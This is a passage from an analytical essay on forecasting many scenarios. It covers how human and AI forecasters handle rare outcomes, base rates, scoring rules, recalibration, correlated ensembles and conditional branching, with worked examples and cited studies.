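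Other failures would affect any forecaster, human or machine, who lists scenarios without weighing them well. One is that small errors in the same direction add up. If a thousand mutually exclusive scenarios each have a true probability of one in 100,000, their combined probability is 1%. A forecaster who never gives any scenario less than one in a thousand will assign them a combined probability of 100%. Scaling the total for all outcomes back to 100% then takes probability away from the likely ones. Errors near zero tend to be overestimates, because an estimate can be far too high but can't fall below zero. A forecaster who examines ten scenarios can be this imprecise about each without distorting the total much, but one who examines a million needs estimates that are accurate to a tiny fraction of a percent, or at least errors that cancel out.

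Overlapping scenarios cause a similar problem. "The government falls over the budget" and "the smaller partner leaves the coalition" may describe the same crisis, and adding their probabilities would then count it twice. Longer lists contain more such pairs, and a forecaster has to find them or model how the events depend on one another. Asking an AI forecaster to write out scenarios doesn't by itself solve either problem.

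A forecaster also has to decide how much probability to leave for possibilities that aren't on the list, and the list is little help with that. One tournament question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea between September and the end of December 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, to everyone's surprise, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters killed a coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. If the forecasts had stayed constant, those scores would correspond to probabilities of about 15% and 19%.

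Probably no forecaster had imagined that particular killing, and a much longer list of possible incidents might also have missed it. The 20% figure still allowed for it, because past confrontations had also begun in ways that nobody had predicted. A list of incidents would have improved on that figure only if the forecaster could estimate how likely the incidents were as a group more accurately than the historical record allowed.

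## How much accuracy the neglected scenarios are worth

Leaving scenarios out of a forecast harms it only if their combined probability is noticeable. That depends on how quickly probability falls from the most likely scenario to the less likely ones.

### Fast and slow declines

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.20 and can happen by a very large number of mutually exclusive routes, each of which is one scenario. Suppose also that the k-th most likely route has a probability of C/k², so the second is a quarter as likely as the first and the third is a ninth as likely. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to 1.645, so C must be 0.20/1.645 = 0.1216 for the total to be 0.20. The top three routes then have probabilities of 0.122, 0.030 and 0.014. A forecaster who thinks of only these three and adds them up will estimate the event's probability at about 0.165.

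If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². A forecast of exactly q has an expected score of q(1 − q), so the error adds (f − q)². Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) call this difference the excess Brier score in *ForecastBench-Sim*. Here it is (0.165 − 0.20)², or about 0.001, which is hardly worth any effort to remove.

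If the probabilities instead fall as 1/k^1.1, the series adds up to 10.58, so C is only 0.0189 and the top three routes have a combined probability of 0.033. The forecaster then gives a 3.3% chance to an event that happens one time in five, which worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.028. On the doubled scale of the IARPA tournament, that would be 0.056, roughly as much as training in probability improved scores in the first week of a question.

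| Routes counted | Probability left out (1/k²) | Expected Brier cost | Probability left out (1/k^1.1) | Expected Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | negligible | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | negligible | 0.047 | 0.002 |

With the fast decline, a person with a notepad gets almost all the available accuracy. With the slow decline, a machine that examined a million routes would forecast much better than the person, but would still miss almost a quarter of the probability. Halving that missing share would take about a thousand times as many routes, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about six trillion times as many.

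Both exponents are made up, and the right one for a real question depends partly on how finely the forecaster describes the routes. Splitting "the coalition breaks up" into a hundred versions, one for each possible quarrel, makes the probabilities decline much more slowly without changing their total. Someone who thinks in broad routes can therefore cover a lot of probability with just three, even if a list of detailed scenarios would have millions of entries.

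### Getting the total without a list

The main reply to the argument for wide exploration is that a forecaster can often estimate the total probability without listing scenarios. If comparable events happened in 20% of comparable cases, the forecaster can say 20% and lose no accuracy in the example above, however slowly the probabilities fall. As with dam failures, the base rate includes events that happened in ways nobody had thought of. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* recalls a mentor's advice to start with the base rate and then update. The people who underrated the missing branches of a fault tree were estimating from causes and had no base rate to start from.

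A simple base rate can be hard to beat. Lee and colleagues paused simulated worlds, gave 24 language models a written report on each one, and asked what would happen next. They then ran each world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to find the true probabilities. One world was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-run civilisations compete. On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, no model did as well as a baseline that averaged the probabilities of the same kind of event in other games. The baseline had an excess Brier score of 0.074, against 0.103 for the best model. But in Micropolis, a city simulator, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate. The researchers ran the models at low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning might have helped.

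Listing routes can improve on a correct base rate if it shows that the case at hand differs from others in its class. Suppose half the cases in a class have a true probability of 10% and the other half 30%. A forecaster who always says 20% is off by 0.10 each time, which adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score per question. In general, the average amount added equals the variance of the true probabilities within the class, so considering more scenarios can't lower the expected score by more than that.

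A single discovery about a route also improves the forecast less when the decline is slow. Suppose the forecaster finds that the most likely route is closed in this case, while the others are as likely as before. With the fast decline, the event's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.078, and missing this would add 0.015 to the expected squared error. With the slow decline, the probability drops only to 0.181, and missing it would add 0.0004. So each neglected route matters least when the neglected routes together hold the most probability, and the base rate is then a better substitute for the list. The exception is a change that affects many routes at once. An approaching election, for example, might affect a thousand ways for a government to fall, but a forecaster can notice the election without going through them all.

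A planner also can't tell from a base rate which route to prepare for. A hospital that expects to lose power in one year out of five still has to decide whether to buy a generator, move it out of the basement in case of floods, or store more fuel. Preparing for the three most likely routes would deal with 83% of the risk under the fast decline but 17% under the slow one, where the hospital would need either a very long list of routes to prepare for or precautions that work whatever the cause.

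### Estimating the probability of the unseen

A forecaster with a record of past causes can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next cause is to be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of observations in the record whose kind appears exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it in the 1940s while trying to break the German Enigma cipher.

Suppose a power company has a log of 200 blackouts, and 12 of the causes in it appear only once. The estimated chance that the next blackout will have a cause not in the log is 12/200, or 6%. This estimate comes from comparing each blackout with the other 199. Only 12 have a cause that none of the others share, so 6% of the blackouts were new relative to the rest of the log, and the next one should be new about as often.

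If cause j accounts for a share p_j of all blackouts, the expected share of n observed blackouts whose cause appears only once is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1) over all causes. The expected probability that the next blackout has an unseen cause is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^n. The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − p_j), which is almost 1 for rare causes.

Forecasters can use this to find out how slowly the probabilities fall in a real case. If an event had happened 200 times by routes that follow the 1/k² pattern, about 5% of those occurrences would have come by a route that appeared only once. Under the 1/k^1.1 pattern, the share would be about 70%. Forecasters can also use the estimate to decide how large the catch-all should be. If the causes in the log add up to a 15% chance of a blackout this year, and 6% of blackouts have causes outside the log, the total chance should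 be about 0.15/0.94 = 16%. This allows for causes that nobody has the concepts to describe, as long as new causes keep appearing at the old rate.

The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Blackouts often violate these assumptions, since one storm can cause several, and new equipment fails in new ways. The estimate also depends on how the company categorizes the causes of blackouts. If it describes them in so much detail that each is unique, the estimated chance that the next blackout will have a new cause is 100%.

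Small samples also make the estimate less accurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error for a sample of size n is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For 200 blackouts, that is an error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a related formula for the number of new kinds in a further sample works well only if that sample is no larger than the first, and can become unstable beyond that.

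Biologists use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains. They can estimate how much variation remains undiscovered without knowing what it is. But *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most such results cover only the total probability of all unseen outcomes, not the probability of each one. The power company can use these results to decide how much probability to leave for new causes, but not to guard against a particular one.

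### Why skill in the tail is hard to see

Some AI forecasters may already be better than others at judging unlikely scenarios, but ordinary scoring would barely show it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier cost is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008, the same as for saying 49.1% about a fair coin. The expected cost in logarithmic score is

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)) = 0.01 ln(10) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

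nats, the unit for scores that use natural logarithms. That is almost 90 times the cost of the error about the coin.

Even with the logarithmic score, it takes many questions to notice that a forecaster is saying 0.1% when the correct probability is 1%. With 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%. With 300 questions, about three events should happen, but the forecaster who said 0.1% would expect 0.3. An examiner who rejects the 0.1% figure whenever two or more events happen would catch the error about 80% of the time, and would wrongly reject a correct 0.1% figure about 4% of the time. The first year of the IARPA tournament had only 85 questions.

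The Brier score can also rank forecasters oddly. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) compares two forecasters of an event that has a 10% chance of happening each day, one who always says 0% and one who always says 25%. Over 100 days, their expected totals are 10 and 11.25, and since lower is better, the first forecaster ranks higher. The logarithmic score would give that forecaster an infinite penalty the first time the event happened. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows more generally that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

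*The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score encourages people to forecast very small or zero probabilities. That seems too strong, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The problem arises when comparing two forecasters whose probabilities are both wrong. An AI that considers a thousand unlikely scenarios and somewhat overrates them can rank below one that ignores them all.

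Larger errors near zero can be detected. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) examined forecasts of 1,367 events and found that OpenAI's o3 model owed much of its lead over the weakest model to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where it was almost always right. Such results can show whether a model is reliable when it says an event almost certainly won't happen, but not whether a forecast of 1% should have been 0.1%.

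Like the manufacturer without a backup supplier, an investor can lose money through an error that barely changes the Brier score. Suppose 1,000 bonds of 1 million each pay an extra 0.5% a year for the risk of default, or 5 million in total, and a default loses the full 1 million. An investor who puts the yearly chance of default at 0.1% expects to gain 4 million, but if the chance is really 1%, the expected result is a loss of 5 million.

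Estimation errors do more harm when the estimates are used to choose among options. *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) considers a cautious investor who buys only bonds with extremely low estimated default risk. Even if the estimates are right on average for bonds of any given true risk, many of the lowest are low by mistake, so the chosen bonds default more often than estimated.

### How well people judge low probabilities

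Some of the difficulty comes from the data. A probability estimated from 1,000 past cases will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points if the true figure is 50%, and by 0.1 points if it is 0.1%, but the smaller error is as large as the probability itself. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) argues that a cautious person might therefore reasonably treat rare events as more likely than their observed frequency, which resembles what psychologists usually call a bias.

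People can still make useful distinctions between low probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test what is lost when forecasters replace exact numbers with coarser categories. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But the tournament that produced the forecasts avoided questions about events that looked very unlikely from the start, so many of the forecasts near zero were presumably about events that were running out of time to happen, which are easier to judge than strange new scenarios.

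With longer forecasts, knowing more helped people identify unlikely events on one topic but not on another. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes with low base rates, up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

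The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, has looked at much lower probabilities. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, a research director there, describes the results in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The public's median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people some known low probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The new medians were one in 15 million and one in 30 million, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

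Nobody knows the true values, so the second answers may not be better. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger said FRI had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, did better with a comparison. Asked for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He put the right answer at around one in 50,000. In this one case, a single relevant base rate corrected an error of more than a factor of ten without any list of scenarios. Early results from a larger FRI experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, also suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of low probabilities than others,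 though Karger warned that these results might not hold up.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and ignoring unlikely outcomes improves a forecaster's score on such questions. But AI systems did reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores for this forecast would be 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores 3.8 and 2.5.

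Events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. They also gave low probabilities to the results on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, their average was 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the same rapid progress led to all four results, so the forecasts count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, says that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but overrate them when asked about them. The post proposed testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can find the true probabilities. Lee and colleagues have since done this with language models. In one simulated world, Micropolis, 940 of their questions were about events, such as certain disasters, with a true probability above zero but no higher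 than 5%. The true average was 1.5%, and all 24 models overestimated it, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. In FreeCiv, the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%.

Some of this overestimation is reasonable. The researchers picked the questions by their true probabilities, which the models couldn't see, and a forecaster who can't tell a 1% event from a 10% event should give both a probability in between. But forecasting the base rate doesn't distinguish those events either, and only 16 of the models beat it in Micropolis and 9 in FreeCiv.

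The models made the opposite error when they had to say how high some quantity might go and nobody had named an unlikely event. Outcomes should exceed a sound forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in FreeCiv, forecasting 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in a test on historical measles cases in the United States, forecasting 20 weeks ahead. This resembles the pattern Morris describes in people, although in FreeCiv the models may simply have underestimated how fast civilisations grow.

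## How AI systems generate, weigh and combine many scenarios

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and surrounding software, that gives probabilities for future events. It typically searches for information, breaks the question into parts or possible outcomes, researches these in separate model calls, turns the findings into probabilities, and combines and adjusts the results. Sotala sketched broadly this procedure in 2016, and researchers have since measured what several of the steps contribute.

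In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a forecast he requested after reading about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (separate model calls that each do part of the work) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources. It listed four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project had little time to get a product through trials, people might not bother with prevention for a mild illness, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. A second company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

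No one will know until 2040 whether these answers were good. The system had read far more than a person can in five minutes, but it condensed that reading into four considerations, only one more than the number of suspects on Flack's list in the Arafat case. Current systems mostly read widely rather than explore a wide range of scenarios.

### What each step adds

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested several steps of their forecasting system separately. The system runs ten agents on each question, each of which chooses its next search based on the results of the last one. A supervisor model then identifies disagreements among the agents, runs further searches to settle them, and changes the average of their forecasts only if it is highly confident. Finally, a formula moves the probability further from 50%. The tests used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public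 benchmark for AI forecasters, and measured accuracy with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding search that adapts to what it finds | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of taking one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Pushing the average away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search helped most. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than always answering 50%. Earlier studies found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues think this was partly because those systems wrote all their queries in advance, and partly because they were given the market price, which already reflects the news. Search can miss the one article that matters. In tests on past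 events, it can also return articles written after the outcome, which happened in an estimated 1.65% of results.

The supervisor is the step most like a person weighing different lines of argument, and it improved the score least. Other ways of having a model combine the forecasts did worse than a plain average. A model that read all ten forecasts and reasoned to a final one scored 0.1168, because it gave too much weight to outliers, and a model that picked the best of the ten scored 0.1191. In preliminary tests for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that a similar supervisor also did worse than the average. Even the small gain in the table may disappear after the last step, adjustment, since Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the adjusted plain average and the complete system.

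That last step, recalibration, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73, so a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. It is used because language models give forecasts too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues describe models answering 60% when something like 85% would be right. But Murphy found no clear gain with his main model, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same formula slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.152 to 0.154.

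Recalibration is also risky for unlikely outcomes. The formula turns 5% into 0.6% and 1% into 0.035%. Suppose a wide search correctly raises the probability of a neglected outcome from 0.1% to 1%. Recalibration would then cut it to about a third of the original 0.1%, and the mistake would barely change the Brier score. Models tend to overestimate rare events, so lowering their estimates is often right, but a fixed formula also lowers the estimates that were sound.

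Before combining forecasts, a system can check whether they are consistent. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, note that models often give probabilities that can't all be right. For example, a model's chances of a candidate losing before and after a certain date may not add up to 100%. They describe a system that won a quarterly contest for AI forecasters by including related outcomes in its questions. For a question about whether a country's first quarter of negative growth would come in the autumn, it also included summer and winter. This is a modest way of exploring possible scenarios, and it probably helped because the alternatives had to share the same 100%, as in support theory, rather than because the system discovered anything unusual.

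Recalibration can make a model's forecasts less consistent. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, and the recalibration formula raises the total to 134%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that recalibration increased the error on such pairs by 61%.

### Training a model to propose more outcomes

In *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to think of outcomes that others miss, an ability that none of the tests above isolates. They gave small open models, mainly with 3 billion parameters, a question and some background news, and had them write ten hypotheses about what would happen. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

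The score had three parts. The first, validity, measured how closely the hypotheses resembled events that did happen. The second rewarded differences among the ten hypotheses in one answer, and the third rewarded covering possibilities that the model's other answers to the same question had missed. A separate program measured resemblance by converting each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A result of 1 meant that two lists, treated as vectors, pointed in the same direction, so the sentences had roughly the same meaning.

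The diversity rewards depended on validity, so that the model couldn't earn points by writing varied but invalid hypotheses. For two hypotheses i and j with validities qᵢ and qⱼ and similarity c, the reward was (1 − c)√(qᵢqⱼ). If c is 0.4 and both have a validity of 0.8, the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If one has a validity of 0.2 instead, the reward is 0.24.

The main test had 456 questions about events in 2024. Each model answered 16 times and so wrote 160 hypotheses per question. Another language model judged whether any of them was correct, and the researchers also calculated what share of the 160 were both relevant and different from the rest. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, the results were as follows, with that share converted into a number of hypotheses:

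| Training | Correct hypothesis among 10 | Correct hypothesis among 160 | Distinct, relevant hypotheses among 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 25.9% | 8 |
| Validity only | 11.8% | 25.7% | 1 |
| Validity and diversity | 8.6% | 30.3% | 15 |

Training for validity alone improved the first ten hypotheses, but the model then wrote nearly the same thing every time and had lost its advantage by the sixteenth answer. A forecaster who can examine only ten hypotheses should prefer that model, while one who can examine 160 should prefer the model trained for both validity and diversity. More hypotheses clearly helped in every case, but less than independent guesses would have. If each answer had an independent 8.6% chance of containing a correct hypothesis, 16 answers would succeed on 76% of questions instead of the observed 30%. Part of the gap comes from repetition, and part from some questions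 being harder than others.

The measures are rough. When Chang and colleagues used two other programs to judge similarity, the share of distinct, relevant hypotheses was 28% and 3% instead of 9%, equivalent to 45 and 5 out of 160. The benefit was also smaller on a second set of 90 questions from a source not used in training. There the full method found a correct hypothesis on 32 questions, against 29 for the untrained model, and its success rate with only ten hypotheses fell from 15.0% to 9.7%.

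A reward based on resemblance to real news about an event may favour hypotheses that repeat background information. One of the paper's examples asked what to expect from talks between Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and Vladimir Putin in July 2024. None of the fully trained model's ten hypotheses mentions Putin. Several repeat the background article, for example by predicting that Orbán would call the war urgent or that Hungary would take over the presidency of the EU Council, which it had already done. The untrained model's hypotheses were more about the talks themselves.

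The method also gives no probabilities. It rewards hypotheses for resembling what happened, so a reasonable hypothesis about an event that had a 30% chance gets little credit if the event didn't happen. A person or model would still have to judge each entry in a list like this.

### How many of the ideas are different

Larger models write better hypotheses, but they also repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times per model. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

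Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those similarity figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be, and people have long favoured the metaphor "time is a river" too.

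Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the answers contained 37 different images, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven answers each. This means the models can produce unusual ideas but rarely do so by default. Most of the rare images came from answers that offered a list of metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 appeared only in such lists. For scenario search, asking a model for many different answers at once may therefore work better than asking for one answer many times.

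Rewording the request helped less. When the researchers told the models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the answers became more varied by the similarity measure. But the effective number of ideas (how many equally common ideas would give the same spread) rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Another remedy is verbalized sampling, which involves asking the model to write several answers with a probability for each, then picking one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer familiar answers, so a model learns to give its most likely answer at the expense of the others. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking the model for all the answers.

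The same study shows that extra answers add less as the list grows. On simple questions with known sets of answers, GPT-4o covered 48% of the set with its first 10 answers, 90% with 50, 93% with 100 and 94% with 1,000. The last 900 answers added 1.3 percentage points. There is no complete list of possible future events, so a forecaster can't tell how many possibilities a model has left out. The Good–Turing estimate, applied to a model's own output, would show when the model was running out of new ideas, but not how many possibilities it wouldn't tend to mention.

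### Why a thousand forecasts can be little better than five

An ensemble combines many forecasts of the same thing. Averaging them helps less when their errors are correlated, meaning that the forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

Suppose each of M forecasts has an error with variance s² (the average squared error, if the forecasts aren't too high or too low overall), and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is the sum of M separate variances and M(M − 1) terms for the pairs, divided by M²:

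[Ms² + M(M − 1)rs²] / M² = s²[r + (1 − r)/M].

The second part shrinks as M grows, but the first part, rs², does not change. The table gives the remaining error variance as a share of a single forecast's error variance.

| Correlation | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

When equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.6, averaging a thousand of them instead of five lowers the error variance only from 0.68 to 0.60 times that of a single forecast. Averaging just two does as well as the thousand if their errors have a correlation of 0.2. So a forecaster with money for more model calls should usually spend it on a source that makes different mistakes.

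*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The contrast may be somewhat too strong, because part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which make all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction even if none of them made a mistake. The comparison is fair only if the questions people answered were about equally unpredictable.

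*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that the strongest models make closely correlated forecasts. When Alur and colleagues averaged repeated runs of their own system, accuracy improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from there to 15. Epidemiologists have seen similar limits with forecasts that did not come from language models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging the forecasts of weekly Covid-19 cases that US health authorities collected would have brought an improvement of 97% if the errors had been independent and unbiased, but the actual improvement was 34%. Many of the forecasting models belonged to a few families whose members had correlations above 0.95.

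Giving forecasters different evidence is one way to make their errors differ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that agents copied one another less when each received its own set of evidence, and that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Adding a weaker forecaster can also improve a combined forecast if its errors are different enough. On a set of harder market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106.

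Disagreement between runs has no value in itself, however. Murphy's system keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against an outcome. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding this summary cut the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and accuracy improved. The runs presumably disagreed because of avoidable mistakes, and it is better to prevent such mistakes than to average them out.

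The formula also shows when errors cancel out across a long list of scenarios. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of N equally likely, mutually exclusive scenarios, and s² is now the variance of each estimate's error as a proportion of the true probability. The proportional error of the total then has a variance of s²[r + (1 − r)/N]. If the errors are independent, a million rough estimates can add up to a very accurate total. But if one model makes all the estimates, its errors are likely to be correlated, and the total for a million scenarios could be proportionally as far off as a typical single estimate.

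### Branching on conditions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event Y if another event X happens, written P(Y | X). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks machines could do something with conditional forecasts that people can't. Ten yes-or-no conditions (whether a war continues, whether interest rates rise, and so on) have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. Each combination is a branch, and the overall probability of Y is the sum over all branches of P(branch) × P(Y | branch).

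A full tree needs 1,023 probabilities for the conditions, each depending on how the earlier conditions turned out, and another 1,024 for the outcome. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 170 hours. Alexander thinks the bill for an AI might be only somewhat larger, but that depends on how much research goes into each branch. If each probability cost $8, as his question about colds did, the tree would cost roughly $16,000, though the branches could share most of the research.

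He hopes branching could also help separate causation from correlation. For example, someone might ask whether a Democratic victory would make a bad economy more likely. A bad economy before the election could cause the Democrats to win and also persist afterwards, so the two would be correlated even if the result had no effect on the economy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the vote. Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 70% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The chance of a bad economy later is then 53% after a Democratic victory and 33% after a Republican one. If the forecaster first branches on the state of the economy before the election, the difference between the parties disappears, because the chance is 70% in the bad-economy branch and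 20% in the good-economy branch, whichever party wins.

This works only if the forecaster includes every important common cause and the estimates within the branches are sound. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. He reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what such questions mean. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually.

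### Tests in FreeCiv

Only one branch happens in the real world, so nobody can check the other 1,023. The institute therefore uses the strategy game FreeCiv, where researchers can rerun a saved game many times to see the whole distribution of outcomes, or change one thing before rerunning it to see the effect.

Lee and colleagues asked their 24 models for a forecast, then revealed one true fact about the later course of the game and asked again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The excess Brier score was 0.119 after the update and would have been 0.117 if the models had kept their old forecasts.

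Most of this error had little to do with the condition. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. The models mainly erred by misjudging the game to begin with, and dividing it into more branches wouldn't correct that. The short reports and low reasoning settings may explain part of this, but a simple base rate from other games scored 0.064.

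The models did better with interventions in a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues told them that part of the population would receive a vaccine, and all 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The effect of a vaccine is easy to reason about, and much has been written about it. Without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat the standard equations for an epidemic.

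*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions in FreeCiv itself. The researchers changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and asked 11 models how this would affect later quantities. They also made placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. A perfect prediction of the effect scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. Most models got the direction right more often than chance, but in the main setting nine of the 11 scored below −0.3, worse than if they had predicted no effect. They shifted their forecasts too much, and by as much for placebo changes as for real ones. Chance alone limited the best attainable score to about 0.39. A model given extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities reached 0.13.

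This kind of overreaction harms plans more than forecasts. Suppose an event has a 45% chance if a policy goes ahead and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and the policy is as likely to go ahead as not. A model that overreacts might estimate 70% and 20%. Its overall forecast is then 45%, close to the correct 42.5%, because the errors in the two estimates mostly cancel. But anyone who used those estimates to decide on the policy would think it changed the event's chance by 50 percentage points, ten times the real effect.

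## How accurate AI forecasters are, and whether wide exploration is the reason

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting contests. In mid-2025, professionals still beat them easily. This improvement doesn't show that the AI systems considered more scenarios, because a forecaster can also become more accurate by, for example, reading more news or finding a better base rate.

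### Parity on ForecastBench

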